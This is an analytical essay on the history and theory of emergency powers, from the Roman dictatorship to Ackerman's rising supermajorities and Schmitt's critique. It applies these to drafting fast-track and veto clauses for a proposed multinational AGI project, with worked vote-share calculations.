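# Emergency powers and their abuse: lessons for fast-track clauses in a joint AGI project

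## Vetoes and emergency clauses in a joint AGI project

Emergency powers are powers that an executive may use only during a crisis. In a declared state of emergency, a government may rule by decree, hold people without trial or spend money the legislature has not approved, and the ordinary rules should return when the danger is over. States have written such provisions for more than two thousand years. Their well-known weakness is that the people who hold the extra powers often help decide when the danger is over, and some of them have kept the powers.

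Governments that jointly fund and oversee a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would face the same difficulty. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines AGI as an AI system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. Members of a joint AGI project would probably insist on vetoes, which would let one member or a minority of members block a decision. Because vetoes can delay urgent decisions, the charter might also contain a fast-track clause, which would let some body act without the usual consents during a declared crisis. The danger is capture, in which one member or a small group uses the temporary powers to gain lasting control of the project.

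No joint AGI project exists yet. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of the most capable AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The nearest thing to joint development is the European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture that several European countries have agreed to set up. It will start with a little over €1 billion and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. For comparison, Forethought expects the largest single training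 run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

### Why members would want vetoes

In most international bodies, a state that loses a vote loses some money or has to live with a policy it dislikes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why losing a vote in a joint AGI project could be much worse. Whoever governs the project decides which values and instructions the AGI follows. If AGI then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives soon afterwards, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly and disarm other militaries without bloodshed. Unless other states checked it in time, it would become a de facto world government and hand power back only if it chose to. Forethought calls this speculative. Progress may hit bottlenecks, and competitors may catch up. But a member that lost its say at the wrong moment might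 never recover it, and that possibility is enough to make governments careful about what they sign.

Forethought prefers an AGI project with several governments to one with a single government because the others can oppose a member that turns authoritarian. In a voting body, they need enough votes to block it.

The right to leave would give a member of a joint AGI project little protection. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans analysed international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses are more common where members decide by weighted or majority vote than where they need unanimity. They interpret the right to leave as insurance that persuades weak states to join organisations that strong states may later turn against them. Under Forethought's proposal, however, members would agree to stop training frontier models (the most capable ones) outside the project.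 A state that left would therefore have no comparable programme of its own, and the remaining members would keep the AI.

Strong members have a different kind of protection. Maggi and Morelli's *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* starts from the fact that nobody can force a sovereign state to follow a vote it has lost. Older models generally assumed that voted decisions can be perfectly enforced, and had trouble explaining why so many organisations require unanimity. This limit also applies to emergency procedures. Half of the computing power in Forethought's project would sit on US soil, so the effect of a decision taken over US objections would depend on Washington's willingness to comply, or on what the other members could achieve with the kill switches and divided model weights that Forethought also proposes.

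### Votes and vetoes in Forethought's proposal

Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The note is work in progress and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but it gives enough detail to count votes.

The project has nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four are essential to the semiconductor supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The US holds 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders share 15%. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, roughly those that agree not to train frontier models themselves. The remaining 23% is for sale in stages to other countries and to companies. Votes are proportional to equity, except that shares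 held by companies carry no vote.

By design, most decisions need only a simple majority, so the US can take them alone. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a small number of decisions while the US runs the project day to day. These "major decisions" need two-thirds of the votes. They include choosing the company that builds the AGI, limiting the values it may have, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), enforcing the agreement, and amending the treaty.

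The US can block any major decision, because everyone else together holds at most 48 votes in 100. Whether it can also pass one alone depends on who holds the remaining shares. If the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes, "two-thirds" means two-thirds of the shares entitled to vote, and the 23% is still unsold or belongs to companies, then only 77% of the equity carries votes. The US would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, which is just enough to pass a major decision alone.

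| Does the 10% vote? | Who holds the 23%? | Total votes | US share | Can the US pass a two-thirds vote alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Companies, or nobody | 77 | 67.5% | Yes |
| Yes | Countries | 100 | 52.0% | No |
| No | Companies, or nobody | 67 | 77.6% | Yes |
| No | Countries | 90 | 57.8% | No |

The result depends on those assumptions. Forethought leaves it unclear whether the 10% votes, because vote share follows equity but only countries with more than 1% of the investment get board seats. The US has 52 points, which is two-thirds of 78, so it can act alone as long as no more than 78 points vote. Other countries can end that power by buying more than one of the 23 points for sale if the 10% votes, or more than eleven if it doesn't. Shares go on sale in stages, so the US would be strongest in the early years. On a stricter reading, two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity,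 including equity that doesn't vote, and the US would always need another 14.7 points, almost everything the other founders have.

The real restraint on the US is a separate requirement that at least two-thirds of the founding members agree. Six of the nine must consent, so the US needs five of the other eight however the shares are divided, and any four founders can together block a major decision. But this requirement appears only in the main text of the proposal. The draft treaty in the appendix includes the two-thirds vote but sets no minimum number of founders. Under that draft, with the 23% unsold and the assumptions above, the US could pass every major decision alone, including treaty amendments, so it could write its own fast-track clause. The omission is probably an oversight in an unfinished note, but the treaty text is what would bind the members.

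Neither version has an emergency procedure. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes something close to one in the original Intelsat. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the US started with 60.1% of the votes, and fourteen kinds of important decision needed the US votes plus another 12.5%, which meant at least some European support. For decisions on space segments, budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had reached no agreement after 60 days, without anyone having to declare a crisis. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it for good, and the US still had to find allies. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

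### The cost of delay and the cost of being outvoted

Sixty days may be far too long for an AGI project. Suppose its members learn that an outside rival is a few weeks from a system that can automate AI research or help design a new bioweapon. They might want to deploy a half-tested model for defence, loosen the limits on what their own AI may do, or take enforcement action against the rival. Forethought's scheme treats all of these as major decisions, on which the smaller founders have protection. Forethought wants the project to have a long lead over competitors so that it has time to slow down, or even pause for months. If a rival closes the gap, the project loses that time, which the nine governments could have used to reach agreement. The project might even provoke the crisis. Forethought thinks that outsiders who feared a world government might steal model weights, cut corners on safety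 or attack.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account of what a voting threshold costs in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Let n be the number of members, out of N, who must agree before the group acts. Each member then expects two costs:

- The external cost, C(n), is the damage from decisions that others take against the member's interests. It falls as n rises and reaches zero at unanimity, because a member can then refuse anything harmful.
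- The decision cost, D(n), is the time and effort of reaching agreement, together with the value of the bargains that never get made. It rises with n, and very steeply near unanimity. At low thresholds the others can turn to someone else if one member asks too much. When every consent is essential, holding out pays.

The best rule for that member is the n that makes C(n) + D(n) smallest. The same reasoning applies to states. Posner and Sykes, quoted in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, observe that requiring a larger majority raises decision costs and lowers "exploitation costs", since fewer states can be outvoted. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) survey the rules in use and judge all of them unsatisfactory. They attribute this more to the difficulty of combining efficient decisions with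 protection for members than to the great powers.

As an invented example, suppose a project has nine members and needs n votes to act. Let the harm from being outvoted be C = 2(9 − n)² and the harm from delay be D = n². Total harm is lowest at n = 6, where it is 54. Now suppose a rival appears and makes delay four times as harmful, so that D = 4n². The best threshold drops to three, where total harm is 108, compared with 162 at the old threshold of six. This is the argument for a fast-track clause. But suppose the crisis also makes being outvoted four times as harmful, because whoever controls the project this month may control it for good. Then C = 8(9 − n)², and the best threshold is six again. An emergency justifies a lower threshold only if it increases the harm from delay by a larger factor than the harm from being outvoted, and near the arrival of superintelligence both could grow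 enormously.

The calculation also assumes that members cannot tell in advance who will be in the deciding group. Buchanan and Tullock treat a rule that names the decider as a different case, because a person who expects to be the decider foresees no external cost. In Forethought's project, everybody knows that the US holds 52%. If a fast-track clause gave the decision to the US, or to a body that the US controls, the US would mainly consider the delay it avoided, while the other founders would mainly consider the risk to themselves, so they could disagree about the clause even if they agreed on every fact about the rival.

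### Six choices in a fast-track clause

A threshold is one number, but a fast-track clause requires its drafters to make six choices, even if they make some only by leaving something out. They can be strict about some of these choices and careless about others.

1. *Who declares the emergency?* Declaring that the emergency exists and that the special powers apply is the invocation. Whoever does it needs a test, and technical vocabulary may not supply one. The US executive order of 29 September 2026 defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever the term "artificial intelligence" covers, and Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that the word can then no longer mark a line at which closer checks begin. A charter that made "superintelligence" its trigger, and took that definition, would be in a permanent emergency. Forethought's draft leaves it to an expert committee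 to decide, if necessary, when AGI has arrived, but provides no such committee for a crisis.
2. *Who receives the power?* It could go to the largest member, a small committee of founders, or the project's director. If the same body also makes the declaration, it can promote itself.
3. *What does the power cover?* A clause might allow the deployment of one named model against one named threat, or it might suspend every veto.
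4. *What can the power never touch?* Vote shares and treaty amendments are obvious candidates. So is Forethought's suggested rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person, because a body that could rewrite that rule in an emergency would hardly need any other route to capture. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to demand something near unanimity, and to put up with the slowness, where a decision could strip them of basic rights.
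5. *When does the power end?* A sunset clause ends it on a fixed date unless someone renews it. The alternative is to wait until somebody certifies that the crisis is over, which raises the question of who.
6. *Who reviews what was done?* The charter may require ratification after the fact, meaning approval by the full membership, a legislature or some other body once the action has begun. It also needs a default rule for the case in which the reviewer does nothing: the power either lapses or continues. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the first course for certain changes, which lapse after a fixed period unless its Executive Council approves them.

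The choices affect one another. A thirty-day limit means little if the holder of the power can declare a new emergency on day thirty-one, and a review by six founders means little if the emergency body can expel founders. But if the six safeguards make the clause so hard to use that it fails in a real crisis, the member with the datacenters may act outside the charter, where none of them applies.

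### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody has invoked a fast-track clause in a joint AGI project, so there is no direct record of what happens. But states, and later international organisations, have made the same six choices many times, usually while afraid of an enemy and short of time. Only some of the people who received emergency powers gave them back on schedule.

The evidence on emergency powers is uneven, and political theorists disagree about whether a written rule can restrain them at all. Historians know the Roman dictatorship and Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution in detail, so these cases can show how a particular safeguard held or failed, but not how often that happens. Statistical comparisons of many countries are better for estimating frequency, but they cannot easily separate the effect of a clause from the effect of the crisis that triggered it. Voting records and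 court judgments show whether legislatures and courts ever refuse emergency powers. International organisations most closely resemble a joint AGI project in form, since their members are sovereign states and some of them hold vetoes, but few of these organisations have ever controlled anything that would let one member overpower the rest. The draft AI treaties concern the right technology, but no government has yet been bound by one.

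## Theories of whether rules can bind an emergency power

A fast-track clause is worth drafting only if the people who receive the emergency power will obey the clause's limits. Theorists disagree about whether they would, and their views lead to very different charters. Some would write the power into the charter and limit it. Others would leave it out, so that an official who has to act without the usual consents breaks the rules openly and is judged afterwards. Sceptics argue that no rule can govern a true emergency, and that most of the restraint credited to law comes from politics. Some lawyers would create no special regime and would keep ordinary law and the courts in charge throughout the emergency.

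### Written limits

In the Roman Republic, a dictator was a magistrate who took charge in a crisis for at most six months. Julius Caesar later ruled under the same title, and some writers blamed the office for the tyranny that followed. Machiavelli disagreed in *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* (1531). He argued that a title gives nobody power, and that Caesar was powerful enough to have easily taken another if this one had not existed. In his view, republics are ruined by authority that citizens seize for themselves, but the Romans granted the dictator's authority by a lawful procedure.

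The case for having such an office is that one person can decide faster than a council or officials who share power and must wait for one another. A republic with no lawful way to act quickly must, in urgent danger, either keep its rules and fall or break them. Breaking them may save the city once, but people get used to the idea that the law may be broken for good reasons, and eventually someone uses that excuse to do harm.

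But voters can grant too much power. Machiavelli addresses this in his next chapter, on ten men whom the Romans elected to draft laws and who became tyrants. The Romans had suspended the other magistrates, so nobody could check the ten, while a dictator ruled alongside consuls, tribunes and a Senate that he could not abolish. A joint AGI project that followed this advice would keep its full council in session, with its own sources of information, while vetoes were suspended.

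Rossiter, in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), applied the argument to modern democracies. He thought no government could survive if it ruled out dictatorship when the life of the nation was at stake. In his view, democratic institutions suit peacetime, so in a crisis the government has to become stronger for a while and citizens have to accept fewer rights, solely to get back to normal. Rossiter proposed eleven criteria for keeping such a regime temporary, and they fit the six choices in a fast-track clause quite well.

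| Choice in the clause | Rossiter's criteria |
|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency? | Start only if the survival of the state and its constitutional order requires it. Those who will hold the power may not make the decision. |
| Who receives the power? | People who represent every group with a stake in defending the existing order. |
| What does it cover? | Follow the constitution or the law in every use of the power. Change no right or procedure more than this crisis demands. |
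| What can it never touch? | Take no measure that is permanent in character or effect. |
| When does it end? | Provide for the ending at the start. Those who hold the power may not decide when it ends. It may not outlast the crisis. Afterwards, restore earlier conditions as fully as possible. |
| Who reviews what was done? | Somebody must remain answerable for every action. |

Four of Rossiter's eleven criteria concern how the emergency power ends. The list covers in much less detail what the power may never affect, although its ban on permanent measures would rule out a good deal in an AGI project, since nobody can recall a model's weights after releasing them. It also includes no default rule for what happens if a reviewer does nothing.

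The larger weakness is that somebody has to apply the list. A word like "necessary" restrains an emergency government only if someone outside that government decides what it means. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) makes this objection to every attempt to control emergencies by definition alone, because a president can easily afford the best lawyers to stretch the text. He would keep the definitions but back them with repeated votes.

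### Majorities that rise with time

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, expected terrorists to strike again at intervals and feared that politicians would add another layer of permanent repression after each attack. Under his scheme, the executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, and for up to two weeks if it isn't. The emergency then lapses unless a simple majority approves it for two or three months. After that, each renewal lasts two months. The first needs 60% of the votes, the second 70%, and every later one 80%.

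Suppose an attack happens on 1 January, the first approval lasts two months, and all 100 members of the legislature vote. The last two columns of the table apply the same percentages to an AGI project whose nine founding members have one vote each.

| Date of vote | Share needed | Votes needed out of 100 | Opponents who can end it | Founders needed out of 9 | Founders who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
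| 8 January | Over 50% | 51 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 March | 60% | 60 | 41 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 May | 70% | 70 | 31 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 July, then every two months | 80% | 80 | 21 | 8 | 2 |

A minority can therefore end the emergency from the second month. By the sixth month, 21 legislators or two founders are enough. If the first approval lasts three months, these dates all fall one month later.

Ackerman expects the thresholds to change behaviour before anyone reaches them. An executive that will later need the opposition's votes has a reason to act moderately from the start. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it at first, when their votes hardly matter, and use the credit they have earned to oppose it later. He also lets the threshold for a new emergency fall only gradually, from 80% to 70% after two months, and so on. This prevents a leader from avoiding the high threshold by letting one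 emergency lapse and declaring another the next day, although a charter would also have to stop that leader from claiming another week of sole power each time.

Rising thresholds give the executive a motive to hide its mistakes, since bad news could cost it the opposition votes it needs. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. The committees would report to the legislature before each renewal vote, in secret session if necessary. The equivalent in an AGI project would be giving founders outside the emergency body full access to its logs and test results.

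South Africa already has a simple version. Its parliament can approve an emergency for up to 21 days and extend it once, for up to three months, by a simple majority. Every further extension needs a 60% majority. Ackerman admires the idea but sees a flaw in it. The African National Congress won 266 of the 400 seats (66.5%) in the 1999 election, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own. Poland limits an emergency to 90 days, with one 60-day extension. Ackerman thinks this is worse, because a government that still faces a real danger on day 151 will be tempted to ignore the law.

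The nine-founder version is better at ending emergencies than at sustaining them. The first renewal needs the consent of six founders, the same number that Forethought's plan already requires for a major decision, so the scheme would relax the founders' ordinary protection for only about nine weeks. From March, six founders who wanted to renew the emergency could usually make a major decision in the normal way instead, provided that they also had two-thirds of the votes. From May, continuing the emergency would need more founders than the ordinary procedure. Renewal would still be useful if the emergency body had to make many quick decisions.

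Rising majorities protect a minority only if votes are spread widely enough, and votes in proportion to equity would not be. In the early years of the project, when only 77 points of equity might carry votes, the US could declare the emergency and renew it at 60% without any ally. At 80%, it would need 61.6 points, and the US and the countries in good standing together have 62. If those countries sided with the US, the other eight founders could not end the emergency at any stage, even if they all voted against it. A charter that used rising majorities would therefore have to count the number of founders in favour as well as their shares.

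Time limits also do little about irreversible acts. Ackerman is mainly concerned with preventive detention, and a government can release detainees and compensate them. An emergency body that deployed a powerful model or copied its weights on day three would have done the damage before the first vote. He also limits his argument to threats that the state will survive. Terrorists may kill a great many people, he says, but they will not replace the government. He concedes that a blank cheque may be a plausible response to a struggle for survival. Some AGI crises would look like such a struggle to the founders, and his argument gives them much less help in those cases.

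### Breaking the rules openly

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) gives the executive a power called prerogative, the discretion to act for the public good without the law's authority and sometimes against it. Locke thought that legislatures were too slow and too large to deal with every emergency, and that no legislator could foresee them all. In his example, an official may pull down an innocent person's house to stop a fire spreading from the house next door. A ruler who abuses this discretion risks resistance and removal. Voigt (2021) finds this unconvincing in *Contracting for Catastrophe* because Locke names no reliable judge of what the public good requires. Locke himself expected people to bear many abuses without revolting.

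In 2003 Oren Gross, a law professor, turned the idea into a procedure. An official who believes that the nation's safety requires an illegal act may commit it, but must openly admit what they did. The people then decide, directly or through their representatives, whether to approve the act or hold the official to account. Abraham Lincoln did something like this in 1861, when he suspended habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) and sought Congress's approval afterwards. Gross thinks the procedure protects the law, because no judge has to stretch a rule to fit the crisis. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, find a forerunner of Gross's idea in Justice Robert Jackson's 1944 dissent in *Korematsu*, the case in which the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime expulsion of Japanese Americans from their homes. Jackson feared the precedent more than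 the expulsion, and compared the precedent to a loaded weapon that any later government could pick up.

In this model, officials hold back because they are unsure whether they will be punished. Let B be what the official gains by acting, F the punishment, and p the chance that the public both condemns the act and manages to punish it. A calculating official acts only if B is greater than pF. If B = 20 and F = 100, the official is deterred when p is one half but not when it is one tenth. An official who is sure that the danger is real, and that people will see it, has little to fear. But p also depends on how much power the official gains by acting. A project director who broke the charter by taking sole control of the most capable AI in the world could reduce p to nearly zero, and the threat of punishment would then fail to deter the abuse that the founders most needed to prevent.

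Ackerman's related objection is that once officials can treat lawlessness as a virtue, they have a reason to whip up panic and go on ruling without law. Voigt adds that the approach offers no route back to normal government. The best reply is that written powers invite abuse too, and let the abuser claim to be following the rules. Without a fast-track clause to invoke, a director commits a plain breach that every founder can recognise at once. That clarity has some value in an international project, where the response of other governments may be the main sanction, especially when the breach is small enough to punish.

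### Whether law can govern the exception

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who took part in the Weimar Republic's disputes over presidential power and joined the Nazi party in 1933, doubted that written rules could bind an emergency power. His *Dictatorship* (1921) contrasts two kinds of emergency rule. A commissarial dictatorship suspends the constitution in order to restore it, as the Roman dictator did. A sovereign dictatorship replaces the constitution with a new one and claims to act for the people, who can make and unmake constitutions. Schmitt's example is the French revolutionary Convention of the 1790s. An AGI project's emergency body would be commissarial if it suspended the members' vetoes, dealt with a rival and then restored the vetoes, but sovereign if it used the suspension to rewrite the vote shares. The other members might be unable to tell on the first day which kind they had.

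*Political Theology* (1922) opens with the line "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Its reasoning is roughly as follows. People can apply a rule only in a normal situation, where they know what its words refer to. Nobody can list in advance every form a mortal danger might take or what ending it will require, so a constitution can at most name the person who acts. That person then decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it, and anyone who can decide those things holds the highest power in the state, whatever limits the constitution sets.

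This is a good argument against relying on definitions, but it is weaker against procedures. To apply a rule that the power lapses after 60 days without six votes, the members only have to check the date and count the votes. They don't have to forecast the danger. Schmitt could answer that a leader with an army can ignore the count. That may be true, but it is a claim about obedience, and the limits of human foresight don't support it. Voigt also thinks Schmitt exaggerates those limits. Constitutions last less than 20 years on average, so drafters get regular chances to update them. This is less reassuring for AI, where 20 years is a very long time.

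Two American law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, share Schmitt's doubts about law but don't expect tyranny to follow. *Terror in the Balance* (2007) argues that judges should defer to the executive in an emergency, because it can act faster and knows more, and judges are poorly placed to tell a panicky policy from a sensible one. Posner and Vermeule also doubt that emergency powers grow in each crisis and never shrink. Their later book, *The Executive Unbound*, argues that legislators and courts mostly don't restrain presidents, but that presidents still need the public's trust to get anything done and face elections, parties and a hostile press. A well-meaning president will even accept limits voluntarily, for instance by appointing political opponents or inviting outside investigators, to show good faith in a way that an ill-meaning president would find too damaging to imitate.

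Political resistance often needs law to get started. Citizens who would resist a usurper have to agree on when the usurpation has begun, and a missed deadline or a failed vote gives them all the same signal at the same time. Ackerman expects legal definitions to work this way when an executive seeks repeated renewals, because the widening gap between the legal test and the facts gives wavering legislators a respectable reason to vote no. Posner and Vermeule could accept this and still say that the voters' reaction, not the text, restrains the executive. That difference hardly matters to someone drafting a clause, provided the text helps people react.

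A joint AGI project would have no electorate of its own, so its politics would take place between governments and depend on what they could withhold from one another. The four founders chosen for their role in chipmaking could threaten to stop supplies. But the chips already in the datacentres would keep running, so a cutoff would take months or years to have a serious effect, and a member that expected to reach superintelligence within weeks could disregard the threat.

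### Ordinary law and the courts

David Dyzenhaus, a legal philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that officials can meet an emergency without stepping outside the law. *The Constitution of Law* (2006) warns against legal "black holes", where officials act without any legal control, and "grey holes", where some control exists on paper but is too weak to change what the government does. Dyzenhaus considers grey holes worse because they make lawless conduct look lawful. He argues that judges, legislators and officials should work together to uphold legality, and build new institutions where the old ones cannot cope, such as tribunals whose members may see secret evidence. An AGI charter that required review by a panel, but let the emergency body choose what the panel could see, would create a grey hole.

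Vermeule answered in 2009 that nobody can get rid of these holes. Legislators have to write vague standards because they cannot foresee every crisis, and judges apply those standards more leniently when they are frightened. Voigt lists Dyzenhaus among the writers who stress how poorly courts have restrained governments in emergencies, but Dyzenhaus argues that these failures were avoidable and that giving up on legality would guarantee more of them.

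Tribe and Gudridge defend ordinary American constitutional law against Ackerman's proposed replacement. They see it as a body of connected arguments, worked out by generations of lawyers, so a reformer cannot safely keep a few and suspend the rest for six months. They also value it for helping a country remember its mistakes, because a country that treats an emergency as separate from normal times may forget how it persuaded itself to do wrong. They argue that the Supreme Court often reached bad results during the Cold War, but developed useful ways of arguing about rights in dangerous times as it struggled with the cases over nearly twenty years.

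Tribe and Gudridge's practical objections to Ackerman's proposal apply to any fast-track clause. Once the label "emergency" exists, politicians will find it hard not to use it. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, it would be hard to tell the families that the attack did not count. If attacks came every five years and each emergency lasted six months, the country would spend a tenth of its time under special rules. Much of the work that prevents attacks, such as putting information together better, is routine and continuous and needs no declaration of emergency. Tribe and Gudridge conclude that Ackerman's powers are too broad and too short-lived. An AGI project could apply this lesson by giving its security staff a permanent, narrow power to pause a training run or cut off a compromised datacentre, so that fewer crises would require the fast-track clause.

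Ackerman's *This Is Not a War* (2004) answers the charge that he cares too much about calming the public by pointing to the danger of a second strike soon after the first, while nobody knows what may happen next. His main argument against relying on judges is that they recover too slowly. The Supreme Court decided *Korematsu* in 1944, Congress compensated the detainees in 1988, and in 2004 the Court had still not formally overruled the case. Ackerman thinks such a cycle is tolerable if emergencies come once or twice in a lifetime. Tribe and Gudridge point out that the courts did act at the time. On the day it decided *Korematsu*, the Court also held that the government could not keep detaining citizens whose loyalty it accepted, though by then most of them had spent about two years in the camps.

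Voigt identifies another drawback of having no special regime for emergencies. A government that responds to a crisis with ordinary statutes may leave them in force permanently, whereas measures taken under a formal emergency can lapse when it ends. An AGI project would also start with no ordinary law to fall back on. Its founders would have to set up a court, give it access to secret technical evidence and persuade it to rule within days, before it had decided any cases.

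### What people would agree to in advance

Voigt uses social contract theory to ask whether anyone should accept an emergency clause, which is a separate question from whether the clause binds its holder. The theory, in the version that economists took from James Buchanan (discussed earlier), holds that a constitutional rule is legitimate if everyone could have agreed to it when the constitution was written. The people in this imagined assembly know who they are and how governments have used emergency powers, but they don't know their own future and may end up in a minority.

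The usual arguments for emergency powers do poorly on this test. Legislatures can act fast when they are frightened. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which is more than 300 pages long, 45 days after the attacks of 2001. Parliaments that cannot meet in person can meet online, as many did in 2020. People give up their weapons and accept a state partly because it protects their basic rights, so they would be reluctant to let it suspend those rights. Voigt imagines a government that detains 800 people to find one terrorist. Someone who might be among the 799 innocents would probably refuse to allow this.

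In *Contracting for Catastrophe*, Voigt gives a different reason for having an emergency constitution. After a shock, people tend to demand drastic action with little regard for how likely the danger is to return, and politicians who want re-election supply it. Calm people can foresee this and may wish to restrain their future selves, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens. Ackerman wants an emergency constitution partly so that the government can show that it is acting, while Voigt wants one mainly to slow the government down. Voigt argues that many actors should have to agree before an emergency begins, the extra powers should be few, the measures should lapse when the emergency ends, and courts should be able to review everything. He doesn't think it useful to specify the triggering events exactly, and would rather require more people to consent.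 The argument appears again in Bjørnskov and Voigt's book *State of Emergency* (2024).

Slow procedures can restrain frightened people without an emergency clause, but Voigt argues that such a clause adds an automatic lapse, which ordinary legislation usually lacks. The evidence on speed is less reassuring for an AGI project than for a state, since 45 days could be longer than the whole crisis. The founders would also be choosing from behind only a thin veil, because each would already know about the US majority. They would still be uncertain about who would govern in Washington in ten years, or whose rival would cause the crisis, and that might be enough for them to agree on some limits. Voigt admits that real emergency constitutions probably reflect the interests of ruling elites more than terms everybody would have accepted.

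### Where the theories disagree about facts

Much of this dispute is about how officials behave, so evidence could settle parts of it. Rossiter's and Ackerman's proposals work only if officials respect a vote or an expiry date even when they could ignore it. Schmitt expected officials to respect such limits only when it suited them. If a leader lost a renewal vote and gave up the power, that would count against Schmitt, especially if the leader still wanted to keep it.

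Gross's proposal works only if legislatures and voters condemn some of the illegal acts that come before them. If they approve nearly everything, officials can expect approval and the deterrent disappears. The case for relying on ordinary law depends on how often courts rule against a government during the crisis, when a ruling can still change something. Ackerman worries that formal powers will tempt governments to declare more emergencies, as do Tribe and Gudridge. Comparisons between countries with different constitutions can at least begin to show whether such powers make declarations more frequent, and they also bear on Posner and Vermeule's doubts about the ratchet.

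Perfect data would not settle other parts of the dispute. Two founders could agree on how likely a clause is to lead to capture and how likely a veto is to block a vital decision, and still disagree about which risk to take. Nearly all of these theories also assume that the holder of emergency power will keep needing other people, such as soldiers who carry out orders, officials who collect taxes and voters who can withdraw their support. Every ruler in the historical record has needed other people. A member in sole control of superintelligence might not, so arguments about Rome or Weimar cannot show whether any rule would restrain that member.

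## The Roman dictatorship

Between 501 and 202 BC, by the traditional dates, the Romans appointed a dictator about 85 times, and none of these men used the office to take over the state. Machiavelli and Rossiter admired the dictatorship largely for this record. After 202 BC, the Romans appointed no dictator for 120 years. In 82 BC Lucius Cornelius Sulla, a general who had just won a civil war, revived the title with much larger powers, and Julius Caesar held it on and off from 49 BC until his murder in 44. Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, treats the later version as a new office under an old name. Comparing the two versions shows which limits disappeared, but it is harder to tell which of those limits had kept the Republic safe.

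### How a dictatorship worked

The Republic had no written constitution, so historians infer most of its rules from what officials did. In normal times, two consuls led the state and its armies for a year, and each could veto the other. Tribunes, whose job was to protect ordinary citizens, could block almost any official act. The Senate, a council of former officials, could only advise, though officials usually followed its advice. In a crisis, the appointment of a dictator normally went as follows.

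1. The Senate advised the consuls to name a dictator. Devereaux finds that they refused only once, in 431 BC, and then gave way when the tribunes intervened.
2. One consul named the dictator, in a ceremony at night. If both consuls were present and disagreed, they drew lots for the right to choose. A consul could name anyone except himself.
3. The appointment set a task. The usual formula, "for the business to be done", meant a war. Other dictators held elections while the consuls were away, put down unrest, or hammered a sacred nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple to ward off disease.
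4. The dictator chose a deputy, the master of the horse, whom he could not dismiss. The deputy's office ended when the dictator's did.
5. The consuls and other officials stayed in office but had to follow the dictator's orders on the task. He could not make laws by himself, although he could propose them to an assembly.
6. The dictator resigned when he had finished the task or, according to several ancient writers, after six months at the latest.

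A consul who named a dictator gave up some authority, since the dictator outranked him. But leaving the choice to a consul did not guarantee a sensible one. In 249 BC the Senate told Publius Claudius Pulcher, a consul who had bungled his own command, to name a dictator, and in his anger he chose his former slave Claudius Glicia. The appointment was legally valid, and Glicia resigned only because of the outrage that followed.

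Historians disagree about whether six months was a firm limit. In Cassius Dio's *Roman History*, a speaker claims that earlier Romans never appointed a dictator for longer. In a passage translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Zonaras 7.13 Part IV* (2016), the Byzantine writer Zonaras says the limit existed because a man who held so much power for longer might start to want a monarchy. In the nineteenth century Theodor Mommsen, a historian of Roman public law, treated the six months as an absolute rule. But the legal historian Marc de Wilde, whose work van den Berge discusses in *Roman Dictatorship*, found that six of 94 recorded dictators stayed well beyond six months, and that the surviving sources report no controversy about it.

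Mark Wilson's *Dictator* (2021), a full history of the office, concludes that custom required a dictator to resign once he had completed his task, however long that took. According to Bellomo's 2022 review, Wilson adds that Sulla would never have risked breaking a real six-month rule, because that could have invalidated all his acts. This argument is weak, since Sulla's powers came from a special law that set no term. The six overruns are better evidence for his view. If Wilson is right, the dictatorship had no true sunset clause, and the dictator himself judged when the emergency was over. That would violate one of Rossiter's criteria, although Rossiter took Rome as his best example.

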